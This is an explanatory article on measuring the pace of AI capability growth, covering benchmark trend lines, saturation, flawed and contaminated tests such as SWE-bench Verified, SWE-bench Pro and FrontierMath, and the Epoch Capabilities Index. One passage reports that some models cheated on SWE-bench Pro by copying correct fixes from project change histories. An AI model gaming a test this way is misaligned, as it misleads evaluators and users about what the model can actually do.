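# Measuring how fast AI capability advances, and why assessments of AI tools go out of date within a year

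## What a capability trend line is, and why an assessment needs a date

A capability trend line is a curve that researchers fit to the scores of the most capable AI models, plotted against their release dates. Its slope is an estimate of how fast AI is improving. The capability frontier is the best performance of any model available on a given date, and a trend line shows how that frontier has moved.

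Most of what people know about AI tools comes from point-in-time assessments rather than trend lines. These studies cover what particular AI systems could do when somebody ran them. For example, a hospital tries a chatbot on old case notes, or an economist gives half of a firm's programmers an AI assistant, and a journal publishes the result some time later. Trend lines give readers of these studies a rough idea of how much has changed since the systems were tested.

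### How a test becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to many AI models to compare their scores. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The evaluator sends the model a short instruction, the question and four possible answers. A small program extracts the model's chosen letter from the reply, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. For coding benchmarks, the evaluator instead runs the model's code against a set of software tests.

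Even the simple kind of trend line is noisy. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point, and the standard error for a model that gets about 77% right is roughly three points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, gave the test to gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, under several prompts and randomness settings. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch could not tell that spread from chance.

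A benchmark also does little to distinguish between models that score near 0% or 100%. In Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong secondary-school students. GSM8K could therefore show little further improvement, while the mock AIME could hardly separate GPT-4 from weaker models.

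A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more precisely, requiring both that the differences among the top models be within statistical noise and that their scores be close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores bunch together well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks examined in the paper showed saturation.

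### What surrounds the model

A score always reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test (many evaluators say "scaffold"). The harness has little effect on a quiz, but on a task like repairing a bug in a large program, it determines which files the model can open and which commands it can run. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

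Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance, including choosing a harness. METR, a research group that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, describes its process on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The staff first try the new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness, and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then launch about a thousand runs on the real test set, six for each task, and check the runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

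Evaluators who use different prompts or settings get different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same test on it 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch suspects the settings but could not trace the cause, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the leading models' score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% the following autumn. Two evaluators' scores for the same model can therefore differ by as much as the leading models improved in most of a year.

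Product names often leave out two more variables, reasoning effort and capability tier. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on the mock AIME without thinking and 78% with a large thinking allowance. A capability tier is a model's place in its maker's range, from small and cheap to large and expensive. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day in July 2026, and they score 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2 on Epoch AI's general scale. Someone who writes only that they "tested GPT-5.6" could therefore mean any of three models whose scores differ by up to almost five points.

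### From scores to a line

That general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI estimates jointly from 41 benchmarks. It makes a convenient worked example, because all the data are public. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a measure on which the old models and the new ones both have informative scores. A saturated benchmark will not do.
2. Plot each model at its release date. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use the day on which the developer first announced the model.
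3. Keep only the models that set a record, meaning that they scored higher than everything before them.
4. Fit a line through the record-setters. The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points.
5. Read off the slope.

A few entries from Epoch AI's table, as it stood on 1 September 2026, show how the third step works.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Record? |
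|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | yes |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | no |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | yes |

The trend line leaves out DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4. Both were strong models, but the line is meant to track the frontier, and if it included every small or cheap release, it would track the average release. METR (2026) used similar reasoning when it measured its models again on a new set of tasks. The models it left out included some that were so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the trend.

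Epoch counts thirteen record-setters from September 2024 to June 2026 among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their scores run from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, and the fitted slope is 14 points a year, close to the nearly 15 given by the two end points alone. Thirteen models is still a small sample, even though records fall often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites an Epoch count in which the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. The slope also depends on which models are included. For models without reasoning, Epoch's line rises by only 6 points a year.

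The slope is usually more trustworthy than any single point on the line. Kwa and colleagues point out that if METR's tasks are easier than other tasks of the same length, every model looks better than it should. The whole line then shifts upwards, but its slope barely changes. This holds only for errors that all the models share. If evaluators had elicited the newer models' abilities more carefully than the older ones', the slope would be wrong too.

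### Growth per year and doubling time

Fourteen points a year is a sensible way to describe growth in the ECI because its units are abstract and it has no meaningful zero, so GPT-5 at 150 is not "15% more capable" than a model at 130. Other measures have a real zero and grow by multiplication. One is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% time horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025).

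No straight line fits numbers like these, so researchers fit one to their logarithms:

log(horizon) = α + β × release date

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps upwards are equal multiplications. The slope β therefore gives a doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing measure doubles, which is log 2 divided by β. To turn a doubling time into growth per year:

factor per year = 2 to the power of (365 ÷ doubling time in days)

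A measure that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, growing by a factor of eight. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, or a factor of about 3.4 a year. Their 95% interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to yearly factors of 4.6 to 2.9. Modest-looking differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, the measure grows by a factor of about 12 if it doubles every 207 days and 64 if it doubles every four months.

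The choice of an exponential curve is a judgement based on the data so far. METR tried a straight line and a hyperbola on the horizons up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and later flattens, because the data showed no sign of flattening yet. Without that sign, tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason to describe the past with an exponential, but a weaker reason to expect the next three years to follow one.

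### Four dates

Every point-in-time assessment has four dates: when the developer released the model, when researchers tested it, when the study was published, and when someone reads the study. People often confuse these dates, partly because the publication date is the one printed at the top.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinical study that goes wrong in this way. The dates added here are invented. Doctors give written cases to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, using one plain prompt and no reasoning, tools or web search. The model gets most of the cases wrong, and the doctors report this accurately. The table compares GPT-4o mini's ECI of 126.9 with that of the best model in Epoch AI's data at each date.

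| Date | Event | Best model available | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 3.1 |
| January 2025 | The doctors run the test | o1, 142.7 | 15.8 |
| 20 March 2026 | A journal publishes the study | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 31.7 |
| August 2026 | A clinician reads about it | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 35.6 |

The last column shows the frontier lag, the distance between a given model and the frontier at the same date. The evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model a study tests and the study's publication, which is twenty months here.

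The doctors' data remained correct over those two years, but the wording changed. They conclude in their abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", where LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A clinician who sees the headline in August 2026 reasonably takes it to be about the AI on her own computer. She needed to know the name of the model, its settings and the month of the test. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, treats this as partly a problem of grammar, because a past-tense observation about one model turns into a present-tense claim about a population of models that keeps changing.

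A trend line can partly correct an outdated assessment. The frontier rose by about 20 points between the test and the headline, and a reader who knew only the test date and the slope of 14 points a year would have estimated 22. But the doctors had picked a small model that was already six months old, so it was almost 16 points behind the frontier on the day of the test. A reader who does not know which model they used cannot work out that lag from a trend line.

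A gap of 35 points does not prove that the conclusion is wrong, either. Index points do not measure diagnostic accuracy, and nobody in the example has given the cases to a newer model. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they measure distance from the frontier, and that a frontier model might fail as well. Iacono adds that claims go out of date at different speeds. A ranking of models can be out of date after one release, while a finding about whether students trust a chatbot may hold for much longer. He therefore separates model age, the time since the newest tested model came out, from claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still has support after the models and tools have changed.

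Large official assessments also go out of date quickly. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published an early update that autumn because a yearly report could not keep up. In the meantime, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. A score may also need a version number as well as a date. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its index with harder ones, the top score fell from 73 to 50 even though no model had got worse (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*).

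The cases that follow raise three questions. The first is how fast the frontier moves, which single benchmarks, the ECI, METR's time horizon and the AI companies' internal figures measure in different units. The second is whether anyone can compare two models fairly when their harnesses and prices also differ. This question comes up with one model's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 and with the cheaper models that catch up with the frontier. The third is how long a finding about a tool stays current. Two randomised trials and several audits of published research provide evidence on this.

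## One benchmark at a time: SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tier 4

The simplest trend line follows the best score on a single benchmark. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a research mathematics test, rose from low to near their ceilings within two years. The models did improve over that time, but neither curve gives a dependable rate of improvement, partly because of the shape such curves have even when nothing goes wrong.

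### Why steady progress looks uneven

A benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. A weak model fails almost all of them, so a modest improvement adds only a few of the easiest. In the middle of the range, the same improvement adds many tasks at once. Near the top only the hardest tasks remain, and the gains shrink again. This gives an S-shaped curve, which researchers usually describe with the logistic function:

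score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the benchmark. It equals the logit of the score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). Suppose that each generation of models raises x by exactly 2:

| Generation | x | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 46 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 22 |

Progress is steady in this example, but anyone tracking the score would report that it sped up and then slowed down. The slope in percentage points depends on whether scores are near the bottom, middle or top of the benchmark's range.

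Real models show the same effect. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 7% on the mock AIME and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 87%. On Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems, the same two models score 1% and 25%. The gains are 80 and 24 percentage points, but in logits they are much closer, at roughly 4.5 and 3.5.

The curve also makes scores near the ceiling imprecise. An error of three points changes x by about 0.1 when the score is 50%, and by about 0.6 when it is 95%. Converting scores to logits doesn't remove this problem, and the conversion works only if a perfect score is possible.

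Flat stretches are hard to interpret too. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Of the 1,079 curves of record scores they sorted by shape, 460 grew steadily, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed nearly flat and then jumped. They give three possible reasons for a flat curve: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling, which may be below 100% because, for instance, some test items are mislabeled. The study covers only curves with at least five record scores over at least a year, and its data stop in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. But the question of why a curve is flat came up again with SWE-bench Verified.

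### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report filed with the project and the code as it stood before the developers dealt with the report, and must write a change to that code. The human developers' fixes changed about 17 lines on average in the sample for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of whether maintainers would accept code that passes the benchmark.

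The evaluator grades the change with two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second checks that everything else still works. A model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

In October 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. In August 2024 the best model solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the original. The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*), and some of them had tests that rejected correct fixes. To create the subset, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Removing unfair tasks should raise any model's score, so the 31-point rise reflects both better models and a better test.

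Scores kept climbing for another year and then seemed to level off. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slowdown.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the task description doesn't mention. For example, one set of tests calls a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a working fix that uses a different one fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description leaves out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes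 one bug, but its tests also check two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

Label errors of this kind lower the highest score a model can fairly reach. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if nobody could solve them fairly, the maximum was 83.6% and the best models had almost reached it. Going from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of about 0.35 logits if the maximum is 100%, but about 1.25 logits if it is 83.6%. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from the test. The true number of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of only 5–10% for the error rate.

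However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination, meaning that test material was in the model's training data. In one case the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced such a parameter. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire gain over the previous six months.

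OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks before, but they don't establish how much this exposure raised the models' scores.

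Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a plausible score can contain two large errors that offset each other. An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, ten points above the supposed ceiling. A strong model may be able to guess what an unfair test requires, or it may have seen the solutions in training, and the score alone can't show which.

Two scores on SWE-bench Verified may not come from the same test. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks, while Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later models on all 500. Epoch AI uses 484 and expects leaving out the other 16 to make very little difference. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. Scores improved significantly after the upgrade, and Epoch's default chart now shows only results from the new version. Combining the old and new results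 in one trend would overstate how much the models improved.

### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the new tasks as harder and more varied, with code that models had not yet seen. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

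That is about seven points a month, compared with about one point a month on SWE-bench Verified over a largely overlapping period. Both figures are for leading models working on real software, so whether a forecaster thought AI programming was slowing down would have depended mostly on which of the two charts she had seen.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the replacement as well, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation about five months after making it.

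The top score of 80.3% might be legitimate, but only on the more generous estimates of how many tasks can be solved. Even if only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model could legitimately score higher, because some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers rejected 34.1% of the tasks, including 9.4% of the benchmark for which they chose this fault most often. Counting only the other rejected tasks as unsolvable puts the ceiling at about 75%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which would allow a legitimate score of up to 76 to 85%.

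According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis found that some models had cheated on SWE-bench Pro by copying the correct solution from a project's record of past changes. It replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test in its coding index in mid-June. After the change, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8.

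### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath avoids some of these problems because Epoch AI keeps nearly all of its questions private. Each question has a definite answer, which the model submits as a short program, and the grader gives one point or none.

The benchmark began in late 2024, when the best models solved about 2%. One of the mathematicians who later wrote problems for it recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people expected scores to stay below 5% for years. Within months they were between 10% and 25%, and Epoch commissioned Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Two are public, which leaves 48 for testing. The best scores since then look like a steep curve:

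| Date | System | Score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original problems |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original problems, by hand in a web app |
| By March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original set, two problems repaired |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | Own harness, up to 48 hours a problem |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set |

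The launch figure comes from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The early scores are coarse, since each of the 48 problems is worth about two percentage points. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set its record by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference Epoch did not consider statistically significant.

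The testing conditions also changed, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records. In November 2025 Epoch multiplied the models' token budget by ten because they kept running out of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It reran only a selection of recent, high-scoring models. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems. One fault came from its own grader and had kept several OpenAI models from being credited with a correct answer.

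The May 2026 score of 48% came from a system that *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes, in which several agents built on Google's Gemini models tackle a problem in parallel and review one another's work. It solved 23 of the 48 problems, with no limit on tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the underlying model, scored 19% in the standard harness. The extra 29 points came from the system's organisation, tools and additional computation, so a trend line through this point combines progress in models with progress in the systems built around them.

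Epoch AI then corrected the problems themselves. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to a notice dated 11 May 2026 in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human checks, the share was 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch repaired 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

If 19 of the original 50 problems had errors that made a correct answer impossible to score, at most 31 were solvable, and the 23 solved in May were already about three quarters of those. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The climb from 48% to 97.6% therefore includes some points that Epoch had wrongly withheld from earlier systems. The correction can't explain the whole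 climb, since going from three quarters to nearly everything is still a large step on the S-curve.

The size of the improvement is hard to measure because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every Tier 4 problem. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 98%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41 (97.6%), so even a much better model could solve only one more. If the problems were a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% interval around that score would run from about 87% to over 99%. In logits, this interval is about three times as wide as the one around a score of 23 out of 48.

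Contamination is a smaller worry here, but still a worry. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. The difference isn't statistically significant and comes from an earlier model than Astra, but it counts against the idea that OpenAI's early records came from its access.

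Experts' judgments of difficulty poorly predicted how long AI would take to solve FrontierMath Tier 4. When Epoch introduced the benchmark, it warned that some problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". QbitAI reports that Astra solved the last of them about fourteen months after the launch.

### Whether harder benchmarks solve the problem

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Tier 4 lasted fourteen months. OpenAI withdrew its support from SWE-bench Verified after eighteen months, and SWE-bench Pro lasted ten months from its launch to OpenAI's retraction. These are prominent tests that failed, so they aren't representative of benchmarks in general. Akhtar and colleagues found that just over half of 60 benchmarks were not saturated.

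Continuing to write harder tests works quite well for ranking today's models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) has 77 long command-line tasks. GPT-6 Astra completes 48.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.6% and GLM-5.3 15.6%. These scores are in the part of the S-curve where differences between models show up best, and they leave plenty of room for improvement.

It is easy, however, to make a benchmark too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open, so there were no published solutions for a model to memorise. Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. The results therefore give almost no information about how those four compare, and a trend line can't begin until more models score above zero. The comparison with Astra was also uneven, because its prices weren't public at the time. The evaluators charged its work at GPT-5.6 Sol's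 lower rates, so the attempts that reached the nominal limit of $300 actually cost $545 to $572.

Another approach is to remove the ceiling on scores. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks for mathematical constructions and scores each by its ratio to a reference, so a model that beats the reference scores above 1. On problems where the reference was the best published result, Astra averaged 0.998 with tools, matching 29 references and beating none. Scores on these problems are still limited by the state of human knowledge, or perhaps by the mathematics itself. On the other 39 problems Astra averaged 1.765, but that average is sensitive to single cases. Tools raised its ratio on one problem from 3 to 9, which alone added 0.15 to the average. It isn't clear that tripling the ratio for one construction is more progress than slightly improving ten others.

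New tests also bring new errors, and evaluators tend to find them late. Both of OpenAI's audits came after scores had reached about 80%, and Epoch didn't publish its large correction until about a year after Tier 4 opened. Better models help find these errors. OpenAI used agents to inspect SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch's review also relied on AI. Future benchmarks may start with fewer errors, although a review by current models will probably miss some that matter only when stronger models are tested.

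A larger problem for a trend line is that each replacement benchmark has its own scale. Builders of a harder test choose tasks that current models often fail, so its starting score reflects their choices as much as the state of AI. The drop from 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro reflected a harder test, not a decline in ability, and later gains on Pro can't simply be added to earlier gains on Verified. Evaluators can connect the two scales only by running some of the same models on both tests. Scale AI did this and found that the same four models led on each, with much lower scores on Pro. If enough models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical model can estimate how hard each benchmark is and place all the AI models on one scale. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index this way.

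## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. DeepMind paid for the research, and its Gemini models are among those on the scale.

### The equation

The index rests on one equation, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

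score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The unknowns are:

- C_m, the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- D_b, the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b, the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

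The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, whereas scores climb slowly on a benchmark that mixes easy tasks with very hard ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08.

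| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating models close to its difficulty, but it also saturates sooner. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, that takes about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

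The equation comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. The original method works on single questions, each with its own difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for single questions are often unavailable. This lets them include many more benchmarks, but it also makes the index depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, for example, would double the weight of its questions in the fit.

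The exact shape of the curve matters less. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well.

### Comparing models that share no test

Solving the equation for capability gives:

C_m = D_b + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α_b

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The logit of 88% is 2, and 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10, so the model is 10 points above the easy benchmark. The logit of 12% is −2, so the model is 10 points below the hard benchmark. The two benchmarks are therefore 20 points apart.

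Model A has a score only on the easy benchmark, 73%, which puts it 5 points above that benchmark. Model B has a score only on the hard benchmark, 27%, which puts it 5 points below. If the easy benchmark is at 130, everything else follows:

| | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 130 |
| Model A | 135 |
| Linking model | 140 |
| Model B | 145 |
| Hard benchmark | 150 |

Model B is 10 points more capable than model A, although they share no test and B's raw score is much lower.

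An error in the linking model's scores carries over to everything it links. If a better harness had raised its score on the hard benchmark from 12% to 15%, the two benchmarks would come out less than 19 points apart and B's lead over A would shrink to about 8.7. With many linking models, such errors partly cancel. The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would be poorly connected to the rest.

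The quality of the scores varies. Epoch AI's own tests use a consistent set-up, but the scores it collects from elsewhere generally don't come from the same harness for every model. Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch tries to limit the effect of this selection by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones.

### Why the scale needs two anchors

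Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities. In the paper, it starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in capabilities over time is not built into the method.

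The scores alone don't determine the scale, however. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Someone therefore has to choose two values to fix the scale, much as the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water.

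Ho and colleagues anchor their scale to one benchmark, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead uses two models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an early edition, Epoch AI assigned the 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort.

One unit on the paper's version of the scale is about 24 ECI points. The paper puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5, at high effort, at 2.65, and this gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points.

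Epoch describes the scale as linear, which means that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity concerns benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, for example, a ten-point rise always adds 2 to the logit of a model's expected score. The two rises may not be equally useful to users.

### The frontier's rate and the link to time horizons

In the paper, the capability frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of about 11 to 16, which is close to the 14 points that Epoch later found for reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are also about 13 points apart.

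This rate doesn't depend on a few influential benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also looked for signs that developers had trained their models for well-known benchmarks. They compared nine benchmarks for which a large AI company had published its own results with ten for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. But this is a fairly weak test, because a company can train for a benchmark without publishing its score.

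The choice of starting date makes more difference. The main analysis begins in 2023, and including the sparse data from earlier years lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The longer series puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people found the later step less striking. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later change felt gradual because people saw several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable.

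To give the abstract units some meaning, the paper relates them to METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. The capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for 18 single benchmarks was 0.62. The fitted relationship is:

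time horizon = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

For o3, with a capability of 2.51, this gives 108 minutes.

The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about 5 months for the horizon, but a footnote gives about 4. In the footnote's calculation, a rate of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, which is one doubling every 4.1 months. The footnote's figure is the better one, because a doubling time of 5 months would require a rate of 0.45, the bottom of the interval. Epoch's rule of thumb from the launch of the index, that 5 points correspond to roughly one doubling, gives a similar 4.3 months at 14 points a year, but it isn't independent support because it also relies on METR's data. All of these figures come from models up to about GPT-5, and the relationship may not hold for much stronger ones.

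### The Bayesian revision

In late 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the index but kept the same equation (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Previously, Epoch found the single set of values that best fitted the scores, then repeated the fit on resampled data to see how much the values varied. It now uses a Bayesian method, starting from very wide ranges for each capability and difficulty and using the scores to work out which combinations of values are plausible.

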